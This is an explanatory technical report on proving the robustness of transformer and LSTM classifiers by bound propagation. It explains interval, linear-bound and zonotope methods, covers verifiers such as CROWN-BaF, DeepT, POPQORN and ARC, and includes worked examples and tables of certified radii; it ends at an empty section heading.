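# Verifying transformers by bound propagation

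## What does it mean to verify a transformer by propagating bounds?

Bound propagation is a technique for proving that a neural network behaves in a stated way on every input in some infinite set. The program that carries out the proof, called a verifier, encloses the set in a simple shape and computes, layer by layer, bounds on the values the neurons can take for inputs in that shape. The resulting bounds on the output hold for every input in the set, not just the ones someone tests.

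Long before deep learning, scientists used interval arithmetic to track measurement errors, and in 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot turned the general principle into abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing computer programs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, dates the first uses of intervals on neural networks to 2018. Verifying transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, took a little longer because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all vary with the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for them, which later authors call CROWN-BaF. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, which encloses the inputs in a different kind of shape.

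### The verification problem

A sentiment classifier, for example, is a network that labels a review as positive or negative. An embedding table first replaces each word with a vector of real numbers, so a sentence of $n$ words becomes a list $X_0 = [x_0^{(1)}, \dots, x_0^{(n)}]$. The network then computes a score $y_c(X)$ for each class $c$ and outputs the class with the higher score. If it labels a review correctly, we want to prove that no small change to the word vectors flips that label.

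"Small" needs a definition. Shi and colleagues pick a set $P$ of word positions that an adversary may alter, and let each vector at those positions move by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$S_\varepsilon = \{X : \|x^{(r)} - x_0^{(r)}\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ for } r \in P,\; x^{(i)} = x_0^{(i)} \text{ for } i \notin P\}.$$

The shape of a perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm $p$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm lets every coordinate change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. The $\ell_1$ norm caps the sum of the absolute coordinate changes at $\varepsilon$, and the $\ell_2$ norm caps the straight-line distance at $\varepsilon$. The same radius therefore allows very different perturbations under different norms. For example, in 256 dimensions an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 contains vectors whose $\ell_1$ distance from the centre is 12.8.

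With $c$ the correct class and $1-c$ its rival, the quantity of interest is the worst margin anywhere in the ball,

$$\delta_\varepsilon = \min_{X \in S_\varepsilon} \big( y_c(X) - y_{1-c}(X) \big).$$

If $\delta_\varepsilon$ is positive, the label never changes. For more than two classes, the minimum also runs over all the rival classes, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). Computing $\delta_\varepsilon$ exactly is NP-hard even for a plain feed-forward network, so no algorithm is expected to be fast on every instance. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is itself a source of hardness, even with a single head and as few as two tokens. A verifier therefore computes a provable lower bound $\delta^L_\varepsilon \le \delta_\varepsilon$. When $\delta^L_\varepsilon >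 0$, the computation is a certificate, meaning a proof that the answer stays the same for every input in $S_\varepsilon$. The difference $\delta_\varepsilon - \delta^L_\varepsilon$ is the looseness, or gap, of the bound.

The set can also have a shape other than a ball. For example, Albarghouthi considers the claim that replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the label. A ten-word sentence with five options per word has almost ten million variants, too many to run comfortably one by one. A box that spans the smallest to the largest value among each word's synonyms contains all of these variants, and a verifier can propagate it through the network once.

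### The operations inside a transformer

Most work on transformer verification concerns encoders, which process a whole sentence at once and suit classification. An encoder layer receives one vector $x_i$ per position. Each attention head turns it into a query, a key and a value by three affine maps:

$$q_i = W_Q^\top x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_i = W_K^\top x_i + b_K, \qquad v_i = W_V^\top x_i + b_V.$$

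The attention score $s_{ij}$ compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$. A softmax converts the scores for one query into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one, and the head then averages the values with those weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. An output matrix $W_O$ for each head $h$ maps the result back to the original size, and a residual connection adds it to what came in, $u_i = x_i + \sum_h W_O^{(h)\top} z_i^{(h)}$. Layer normalisation then centres and rescales each vector,

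$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = g \odot \frac{u - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(u) + \epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}}} + b,$$

with a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$, and a tiny constant $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$ that prevents division by zero. Last comes a feed-forward layer, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 t + b_1) + b_2$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$; it has its own residual connection and normalisation. After $N$ such layers the network pools the positions into one vector, for instance by averaging, and a final affine map produces the class scores. GPT-2, the text generator that Ataei studies, uses nearly the same parts. It normalises before each block instead of after, smooths the ReLU slightly, and lets a position attend only to itself and earlier ones.

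The projections, residual additions, averaging and final classifier are easy for a verifier because they are affine. ReLU and the exponential are harder because they are curved, but each acts on one number at a time. The hardest steps multiply or divide one varying quantity by another, which happens in the scores, the softmax division and the weighted sum of values. Layer normalisation adds another such division, so Shi and colleagues changed it in their models to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed comparable and the bounds became tighter. Liu and colleagues use the same simplification in their standard models, so a good part of the published certificates apply to transformers with slightly altered normalisation.

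Attention also spreads a perturbation quickly. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that from the second attention layer onward, all positions vary even if an adversary can change only one word.

### Three ways to carry a set of inputs

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. To add two neurons, the verifier adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. To multiply a neuron by a negative constant, it multiplies both bounds and swaps them. For an increasing function such as ReLU, it applies the function to each bound separately. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

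Linear bound propagation keeps two linear functions per neuron, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. Affine layers only require substituting one linear expression into another. At a curved function the verifier has to choose a pair of straight lines that enclose the curve over the range its input can take. For a ReLU whose input $t$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line is $u(t-l)/(u-l)$ and the lower one is $\alpha t$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Once the bounds refer directly to the network's input, a formula turns them into numbers. The smallest value of $w^\top x + b$ over a ball around $x_0$ is

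$$w^\top x_0 + b - \varepsilon \|w\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

So an $\ell_\infty$ ball costs $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and an $\ell_1$ ball only $\varepsilon$ times the largest of them.

A zonotope describes all neurons of a layer together as a centre plus shared noise terms. In the notation of Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), it is the set of points $c + Ge$, where $c$ is the centre, $G$ is a matrix of coefficients, and each entry of $e$ ranges freely over $[-1,1]$. The shared noise terms record how neurons vary together. Neuron $i$ ranges over $c_i \pm \sum_j |G_{ij}|$. Affine maps act on $c$ and $G$ exactly, while a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative adds a new noise term to cover the approximation error. A classical zonotope represents an $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly but an $\ell_2$ ball only approximately, so DeepT extends it to handle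 $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations.

A small calculation brings out the difference. Let a network have two inputs with clean values $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, and let each move by up to 0.5. One affine layer computes two class scores:

$$y_1 = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2, \qquad y_2 = 3x_1 - x_2.$$

Class 1 is correct, and we want a positive lower bound on $y_1 - y_2$. With intervals, $y_1$ lies in $[0, 4]$ and $y_2$ in $[-2, 2]$. The lower bound on the difference is therefore $0 - 2 = -2$, and verification fails. With linear bounds the verifier subtracts the two expressions before it looks at any numbers. The term $3x_1$ cancels and leaves $2x_2 + 2$, which is never less than 1, so the label is certified. The zonotope reaches the same answer by writing $x_1 = 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5e_2$:

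$$y_1 - y_2 = (2 + 1.5e_1 + 0.5e_2) - (1.5e_1 - 0.5e_2) = 2 + e_2 \ge 1.$$

The interval result of $-2$ combines a value of $y_1$ that occurs only when $x_1 = -0.5$ with a value of $y_2$ that occurs only when $x_1 = 0.5$, so no input produces both. This error can arise in many places in attention, because a single altered word affects the queries, keys and values.

Linear bounds and zonotopes are exact here because the whole network is affine. Like intervals, they lose precision on nonlinear functions, and occasionally they lose more. In an example from Albarghouthi, the input of a ReLU ranges over $[-1, 1]$ and the zonotope for the output is $0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$. This expression can be as low as $-0.5$, whereas the interval rule gives the correct range $[0, 1]$. But the zonotope also records how the output depends on the input, which usually gives tighter bounds in later layers.

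### Soundness and false alarms

Every such rule must be sound, meaning that for any input in the input set, the true output lies in the output set. Composing sound rules preserves soundness, so a verifier built from sound rules for single operations never certifies a false claim about the whole network. Computers also introduce rounding error, and Ataei builds an explicit allowance for it into the certificates.

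A claim can be true even if the check fails. Suppose the scores of two classes lie in $[0.1, 0.2]$ and $[0.3, 0.4]$. The second class always scores higher, so the check passes. If the intervals are instead $[0.1, 0.2]$ and $[0.15, 0.4]$, they overlap and the check fails, but the network may never produce any of the outputs in the overlap. Liu and colleagues call such failures false alarms. A verifier that can raise false alarms is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a true claim.

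Complete verification methods return a definite yes or no if given enough time. They translate the network into constraints for a logic or integer-programming solver, or split the problem into ever smaller cases. But according to Huang and colleagues, they do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, Google's 2018 language encoder. Verifiers for transformers have mostly given up completeness for speed, which makes their failures hard to interpret. Ataei points out that without a guarantee on the size of the gap between the computed bound and the true value, a weak certificate could mean either that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose.

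### Certified radius, certified accuracy and attacks

Each run of the verifier tests one value of $\varepsilon$. The largest $\varepsilon$ it can certify for an input is that input's certified radius. Researchers find it by binary search, raising $\varepsilon$ if the verifier succeeds, lowering it if it fails, and halving the remaining range each time. In the toy network above, the margin is at least $2 - 8\varepsilon$ by intervals and $2 - 2\varepsilon$ by the other two methods, so the certified radii are about 0.25 and 1, respectively.

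The search required Huang and colleagues to run about 15 queries for each pair of a sentence and a perturbed position. On three-layer networks a query took up to 100 seconds, so the search could take 25 minutes for one word in one sentence. Their results also confirm on trained transformers that the certified radius depends on the verifier as well as the model. When they replaced the fixed linear bounds of Shi and colleagues with adjustable ones, the average certified radius in the $\ell_2$ norm rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on the same three-layer classifier of Yelp reviews.

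Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for an $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance. Misclassified inputs count against it, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy. An average certified radius leaves those inputs out, so a mediocre classifier could score well on it. Shi and colleagues, for example, average over ten correctly classified test sentences. Papers on text have tended to report radii, while *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), which studies small attention models for images, reports certified rates.

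An attack approaches the true radius from the other side. Anyone who finds an input at distance $r$ that flips the label has shown that the true radius is at most $r$, while a certificate at $\varepsilon$ shows that it is at least $\varepsilon$. A failed attack proves nothing, just as a failed verification proves nothing. Shi and colleagues obtained upper limits by trying every word in the vocabulary at a given position and recording the closest one that changed the label. For their one-layer Yelp classifier, with one word perturbed, the averages were:

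| Norm | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-BaF | Closest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.00031 | 1.809 | 13.917 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |

IBP certifies the same tiny radius in all three norms because the tightest box around a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the same in every norm. Linear bounds certify a radius about 1,500 times larger in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is roughly half the upper limit, but in the $\ell_1$ norm they reach only 13% of it. Part of the remaining gap comes from looseness in the verifier. The word search can also overestimate the model's robustness, since it tries only vectors that belong to actual words. The ball also contains every vector in between, and one of those may flip the label at a much shorter distance.

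## What did verifying recurrent networks teach before transformers?

Before transformers, most networks for text and speech were recurrent. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Written out step by step, it is a feed-forward network with one layer per element, and each layer takes in a new element. Linear bound propagation already worked for feed-forward networks in 2018, so recurrent networks were a natural next target. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first method for computing guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks.

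The most common recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Besides the hidden state $h_t$ it carries a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its longer-term memory. At step $t$, four affine maps of the input $x_t$ and the previous $h_{t-1}$ produce vectors $f_t, i_t, g_t$ and $o_t$. The cell then computes, coordinate by coordinate,

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t)\, c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t)\tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t)\tanh(c_t).$$

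The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma(f_t)$ works as a gate that keeps or erases the old memory. All three products are bilinear in this report's sense because both factors depend on the perturbed input, as the query and the key do in an attention score. The results feed into the next step, so loose bounds at step 1 affect the bounds at every later step.

### Planes around gate products

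A verifier can enclose a curve between two lines, but a gate product depends on two variables and its graph is a surface. Ko and colleagues enclose it between two planes. Given a range for each of $v$ and $z$, they look for coefficients such that

$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U$$

everywhere in the resulting rectangle, and they do the same for $\sigma(v)z$. Gradient descent finds the planes. The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each product by its upper or lower plane depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ remain. It needs the ranges of $v$ and $z$ first, and gets them by running similar derivations on the earlier steps.

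This verification is slow. On a server with 16 GPUs, verifying 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 time steps and about a day for LSTMs with 14, or roughly 4 and 23 GPU-minutes per sample.

The main test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Ko and colleagues cut each image into strips and gave the network one strip per time step. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, and with every strip perturbed, the average $\ell_\infty$ radii were:

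| Time steps | Certified by POPQORN | Found by an attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

As the chain grows, the certified radius halves, while the attack needs a slightly larger perturbation to succeed. The most likely explanation is that looseness in the bounds accumulates along the chain, although a longer chain may also be harder to attack.

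The same doubt applies to another of their findings. On digits recorded as pen strokes, they perturbed one point at a time and found larger certified radii towards the end of the sequence. They reasoned that late points have less influence on the overall shape. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) saw the same pattern on image strips in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, but attributed it to the verifier. Approximation error on the first strip passes through all the later steps, while error on the last strip affects only the final layer. We can't tell from certified radii alone which explanation is right. This also makes it harder to use such radii to rank words by importance, as Ko and colleagues tried to do on a question classifier. In a question about a location, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest radii, which is plausible but only an illustration.

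### Cheaper planes and better-chosen ones

Ryou and colleagues built a verifier called Prover that instead samples 100 points in the rectangle and solves a small linear program. The program finds the plane that lies below the product at every sampled point and is as close to it as possible on average. The plane may still rise above the product between the samples, so Prover computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount, which makes the bound sound.

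This correction is exact because calculus leaves only a few points to check. For $\sigma(x)y$ minus a plane, the determinant of the second derivatives is $-\big(\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))\big)^2$. It is always negative, so the minimum can't lie inside the rectangle, and a quadratic equation locates the candidates on the edges. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ minus a plane $Ax + By + C$, interior candidates do exist. Setting both partial derivatives to zero and writing $s = \sigma(x)$ gives

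$$s^4 - (2+B)s^3 + (1+2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0,$$

which has at most four roots.

The tightest plane for each product does not necessarily give the tightest bound on the output. A second version of Prover computes five candidate planes per bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from triangles inside it. All five planes, and any weighted average of them, are valid on the whole rectangle. Gradient descent then adjusts these weights to raise the certified margin for each input. On a two-layer LSTM for MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.013$, this raised the share of certified images from 39% to 89%.

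Prover was also faster than POPQORN. On a one-layer LSTM with seven steps and a perturbed first strip, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image, compared with 348 for the tuned version of Prover and 65 for the untuned version. Both versions certified larger radii than POPQORN, though the comparison used only ten images. Sequence length remained the main difficulty. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and four steps, the tuned version certified 91% of images on a one-layer network and 95% on a three-layer network, but with seven steps it certified only 63% on a one-layer network.

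Ryou and colleagues also certified classifiers of speech and of motion-sensor data, the latter with four LSTM layers of 256 units each. The speech pipeline first converts sound into energies at different frequencies, and the results depended heavily on how tightly the method bounded that conversion. On spoken digits with noise at −80 dB, the untuned version of their method certified 70% of recordings with linear bounds on the conversion and 20% with intervals. For a classifier of 35 spoken words, the tuned version certified 75% of correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. These perturbations are very small, since at −100 dB the peak of the noise is 100,000 times smaller than that of the signal.

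*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes instead. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), its verifier passes a zonotope through plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. The zonotope's shared noise terms suit an LSTM because all the gates at one step depend on the same previous state. *RNN-Guard* (2023), a paper on defending recurrent networks, rates Cert-RNN as more precise and more efficient than POPQORN. However, it wrongly describes POPQORN as an interval method, so its ranking deserves some caution.

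### Certificates for edited sentences

A ball around the word vectors can't represent a deleted or repeated word, because such an edit changes the length of the sentence. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) handles these edits with a method called ARC. The user writes a program of allowed edits, each with a pattern to match, a set of replacements and a maximum number of uses. For example, a program might delete up to two filler words such as "the" and replace up to two words with synonyms. A certificate then covers every sentence the program can generate.

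The number of sentences grows very quickly, but many of them begin the same way. "To the movie" and "to the film" share their first two words, so the LSTM is in the same state after "to the" in both. ARC groups states by how many words of the original sentence it has processed, how many words the edited version has so far, and which edits it has used. It builds each group from earlier ones, combining the states where the last word is unchanged with those where an edit has just been applied to it. For "to the" with exactly one deletion, the group holds two states, one after "the" alone and one after "to" alone.

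The groups still become too large to list, so ARC replaces each one with the smallest box that contains it and continues with interval arithmetic. Joining the intervals $[1,2]$ and $[10,12]$ gives $[1,12]$, even though no edited sentence produces a value between 2 and 10. But for a fixed program of edits, the number of LSTM evaluations grows only linearly with sentence length.

Boxes this coarse certify almost nothing on a normally trained network, so Zhang and colleagues also trained with the bound, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) had done for LSTMs and synonym swaps. They tested on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With up to two deletions and two synonyms, training with the bound raised the LSTM's certified accuracy from 4.6% to 72.5%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.5%. Testing every edited sentence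 showed that the trained network was robust on 77.0% of the test set, only 4.5 points more than the bound certified. A network trained for two duplications and two synonyms still had a certified accuracy of 41.7% when the limits rose to five each, which allows up to about $10^{10}$ variants of a sentence.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ARC with POPQORN on 100 sentences with up to three synonym swaps. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN 12.7 minutes. On the specially trained network ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, but on a normally trained one ARC certified 5% and POPQORN 28%. The comparison is rough, since POPQORN had to cover the synonyms with an $\ell_1$ ball and crashed on 45% of the examples for the trained network. Still, it suggests that intervals work well on networks trained for them and that linear bounds are more useful on normally trained networks.

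### One attention layer as a recurrence

ARC relies on the chain structure of an LSTM, in which each state depends only on the previous state and the current word. Attention has no such state, because the output at position $n$ uses all the earlier keys and values. A verifier could store all these keys and values as one long state, but a box around the possible states can then include some with too many edits. For example, if each word in the sentence "A B" has one synonym, written in lowercase, and at most one word may change, a box around the keys of "a B" and "A b" also contains the keys of "a b", which has two changes.

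Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, get around this by rewriting attention. A decoder-only transformer attends only backwards, like GPT-2. Fix the last position $n$, and write $s_j$ for its attention score with position $j$. Start with $L_1 = s_1$ and $r_1 = v_1$, and for each later position compute

$$L_j = \log\!\big(e^{L_{j-1}} + e^{s_j}\big), \qquad r_j = \sigma(s_j - L_{j-1})\,v_j + \sigma(L_{j-1} - s_j)\,r_{j-1}.$$

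Here $L_j$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator so far, and $r_j$ is the weighted average of the values so far. After the last position, $r_n$ equals the ordinary attention output. For example, let the scores be $0, \ln 3, \ln 4$ and the values $1, 5, 0$. The softmax weights are $\tfrac18, \tfrac38, \tfrac48$, so the attention output is 2. The recurrence gives $r_1 = 1$, then $r_2 = \tfrac34\cdot 5 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 = 4$, and finally $r_3 = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 4 = 2$.

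The second equation closely resembles how an LSTM updates its cell state, with one gate for new content and another for old. The two gates here always sum to one, a fact that interval arithmetic does not use. The verifier, ARC-Tran, recovers part of that information by writing $r_j$ in two equivalent ways, each with a single sigmoid, and intersecting the two intervals. It also handles word order separately, because a transformer adds a position vector to each word vector. If "to" disappears from "to the", then "the" needs the vector for position 1.

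The model had one layer with two heads and no layer normalisation. The experiment used SST2 and allowed up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions per sentence. The table compares the model with the earlier LSTM. HotFlip is an attack that generates hard training examples. "Robust" means correct on every edited version of a sentence, as checked by enumeration. All figures are percentages.

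| Training | LSTM: accuracy / certified / robust | Transformer: accuracy / certified / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6 / 0.5 / 55.1 | 79.9 / 9.1 / 63.3 |
| Random edits added | 84.7 / 0.3 / 61.5 | 80.5 / 9.0 / 67.3 |
| HotFlip | 82.5 / 0.0 / 62.0 | 79.8 / 14.2 / 71.2 |
| ARC or ARC-Tran | 80.2 / 55.4 / 64.0 | 79.2 / 64.8 / 72.7 |

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be more robust than LSTMs or easier to verify. However, part of the transformer's lead in the certified comparison may come from an error in the original ARC code, which included some sentences with three duplications where only two were allowed. Zhang (2024) notes the error in his dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*. He later corrected the LSTM figures for this set of edits.

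The proof covers a single layer. Judging from the equations, this is probably because the state would again grow with the sentence if there were a second layer. In the first layer, the key and value at position $j$ depend only on the word at $j$, and the scan uses one query throughout. In a second layer, they would depend on the first layer's output at $j$, which is an average over all words up to $j$, computed with that position's own query. That query becomes available only when the scan reaches $j$, so the network would have to keep every earlier key and value.

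### From gates to attention

Bounding with planes carried over to transformers almost directly. Shi and colleagues enclose the products in attention between planes, and because a plain product $xy$ is simpler than $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, they can compute the planes with closed formulas instead of gradient descent. Huang and colleagues later used adjustable bounds that, like Prover's, are tuned for each input.

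Transformer encoders do not have the recurrent network's chain of states, in which each state depends on the one before. If only the fifth word of a sentence changes, the first four states of a left-to-right LSTM stay the same, but in a transformer encoder the change soon spreads to every position. The *Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* lists this dependence across positions as a separate challenge for transformer verifiers, alongside products of variables.

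Removing the recurrent chain also has an advantage, because errors then pass through only as many blocks as the network has layers, however long the sentence is. *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of networks that recognise text in images, found that certification took 14 seconds per sample for a vision transformer, 49 for a model with one LSTM layer and 92 for a model with two. As the perturbation grew, the certified share also fell more steeply for the LSTM models, and it dropped sharply once the predicted text was longer than nine characters. The study attributes this to the products inside the LSTM cells, although the three models also differ in other ways.

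## How does a verifier carry bounds through a whole transformer?

A transformer verifier works from the first operation to the last, computing a range for each neuron before it bounds the final margin. It needs these ranges because it can enclose a ReLU between two lines only after it has bounded the ReLU's input. The same is true of every exponential, division and product in attention. Shi and colleagues split the network into $m$ sub-layers for this purpose. Each sub-layer holds the neurons that one operation produces at all $n$ positions, and they treat the margin between two class scores as one last neuron.

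CROWN-BaF and DeepT both follow this order. Between sub-layers, CROWN-BaF stores linear functions, which it traces back towards the input whenever it needs a new range. DeepT instead stores a zonotope and only propagates it forward.

### Backward substitution

Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on one neuron in sub-layer $l$. It starts from the trivial statement that the neuron equals itself. Then it rewrites this expression in terms of sub-layer $l-1$, then $l-2$, and so on until only the word vectors are left. If the current expression is $\Lambda y + \Delta$ and the sub-layer computes $y = Wt + b$, one step gives

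$$\Lambda y + \Delta = (\Lambda W)\,t + (\Lambda b + \Delta).$$

At a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the verifier chooses between the two enclosing lines by the sign of the coefficient, as POPQORN does with planes. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. It then uses the norm formula for a perturbation ball to turn the final expression into a number.

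A verifier could also go forward. It would keep a lower and an upper linear function of the word vectors for every neuron, and build those of the next sub-layer from them. This is cheaper because the verifier never retraces its steps, but it misses cancellations. Take an input $x$ in $[-1,1]$ and let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with the valid lines $x \le h \le (x+1)/2$. The next sub-layer computes $a = h+1$ and $b = h$, and the one after that computes $y = a - b$, which always equals 1. By then a forward pass has already replaced $a$ and $b$ by functions of $x$, so it obtains

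$$(x+1) - \tfrac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; y \;\le\; \tfrac{x+1}{2} + 1 - x,$$

and concludes that $y$ lies between 0 and 2. A backward pass starts from $a - b$, substitutes $(h+1) - h$, and gets exactly 1 before it has to replace the ReLU by anything.

Shi and colleagues trace the general effect to the weight matrices. In a forward pass, an affine layer multiplies the difference between the upper and lower coefficients by $|W|$, the matrix of absolute weights, so the errors can only add up. A backward pass uses $W$ with its signs, so some of the errors cancel.

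Backward propagation requires many coefficient matrices. One backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a gradient, multiplied by the number of neurons to bound. The final margin is a single neuron, so bounding it takes little computation. But every intermediate sub-layer also needs ranges, which require a separate pass back through all the earlier sub-layers. With $m$ sub-layers, this makes on the order of $m^2$ pairs. In a feed-forward block, each position depends only on itself. But once a pass crosses an attention layer, a neuron at position $i$ has coefficients for neurons at all $n$ positions, and the verifier must compute these for each of the $n$ choices of $i$. The total is $O(m^2n^2)$ matrices, where $n^2$ is 1,024 for a 32-word sentence.

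### A forward pass through attention

CROWN-BaF avoids most of this computation by going forward through attention and backward everywhere else ("BaF" stands for "backward and forward"). At each attention layer, it first uses backward substitution to bound the queries, keys and values by linear functions of the perturbed word vectors, then continues forward from those functions.

An attention score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and the key. CROWN-BaF encloses each product between two planes and inserts the stored bounds on the query and the key. Adding up the coordinates gives linear bounds on the score. It then encloses each exponential between two lines, sums the results over the positions to bound the softmax denominator, and handles the division as a reciprocal followed by a product. The weighted sum of the values is again a sum of products, so the same planes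 apply. At the end, the attention output at position $i$ lies between two functions of the perturbed words alone:

$$\Omega_i^L x^{(r)} + \Theta_i^L \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; \Omega_i^U x^{(r)} + \Theta_i^U.$$

Here $x^{(r)}$ is the concatenation of the perturbed word vectors. Words that the adversary can't change are constants and go into $\Theta_i$. The verifier therefore needs only one such pair of matrices per sub-layer and position, or $O(mn)$ in all.

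The stored bounds also save work in later sub-layers. When a backward pass from one of these sub-layers reaches the attention output, the verifier substitutes the stored bounds, which are already written in terms of the input. The pass never goes through attention, so position $i$ never needs coefficients for the other positions of the intermediate sub-layers. This leaves $O(m^2n)$ matrices, fewer by a factor of $n$. The matrices $\Omega_i$ get wider with each additional perturbed word, but Shi and colleagues assume that an adversary changes only a few words.

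The shortcut gives up any cancellation between operations before and after the attention output. To measure the loss, Shi and colleagues compared three versions of the verifier with one word perturbed. They had to shrink the hidden sizes of their models by 75% because the fully backward version was so expensive. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the average certified radii and computation times on a TITAN X GPU were:

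| Direction | Yelp: radius / time | SST: radius / time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 / 12.4 s | 0.366 / 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 / 140.4 s | 0.439 / 178.8 s |
| Combined (CROWN-BaF) | 0.946 / 26.0 s | 0.439 / 24.3 s |

Propagating bounds forward throughout shrinks the radius by 37% on Yelp and 17% on SST. The combined version gives almost the same radius as the fully backward one and is five to seven times faster. But Shi and colleagues do not give the depth of these small models, and depth probably matters. The verifier takes the shortcut once per attention layer, so in a network with six, the bounds on each later layer build on bounds that already contain the losses from earlier layers.

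### The same layer with a zonotope

A zonotope moves through the layer in one direction and still keeps many of the cancellations that forward linear bounds lose. To handle $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls, Bonaert and colleagues supplement the usual noise terms with a second group that share a norm limit. Their multi-norm zonotope is the set of points

$$c + A\phi + Be, \qquad \|\phi\|_p \le 1, \quad e_j \in [-1,1].$$

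If an adversary can move one word vector by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, then $c$ is the clean input, $A$ has the entry $\varepsilon$ for each coordinate of that word, and $B$ is empty. The set is exactly the perturbation ball. Neuron $i$ ranges over

$$c_i \pm \big(\|A_i\|_q + \|B_i\|_1\big), \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are its rows of coefficients. The difference from a box can be large. If the word vector has 128 coordinates, their sum can change by at most $11.3\varepsilon$ in an $\ell_2$ ball and by $\varepsilon$ in an $\ell_1$ ball. In the smallest box around either ball, it can change by $128\varepsilon$.

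Affine steps, including the simplified layer normalisation, act on $c$, $A$ and $B$ exactly, and everything else adds noise. At a curved function $f$, the verifier finds two parallel lines $\lambda t + C_1$ and $\lambda t + C_2$ that enclose the curve over the range of $t$, and writes

$$f(t) = \lambda t + \frac{C_1+C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2-C_1}{2}\,e_{\text{new}}.$$

Du and colleagues use the same construction for recurrent networks. For a ReLU on $[-1,1]$, the construction gives $t/2 + 0.25 + 0.25\,e_{\text{new}}$, and $e_{\text{new}}$ remains the same variable in later layers. In the example above, $a$ and $b$ both contain $0.25\,e_{\text{new}}$, so the error cancels when the network subtracts them. The result is exactly 1, even though the method only propagates the zonotope forward.

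Zonotopes also have a disadvantage, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *GaLileo*, a paper on tighter softmax bounds. The two lines that enclose a curve have to be parallel, whereas linear bound propagation can tilt each line to fit its side of the curve. So neither design is tighter in every case.

### Too many noise terms

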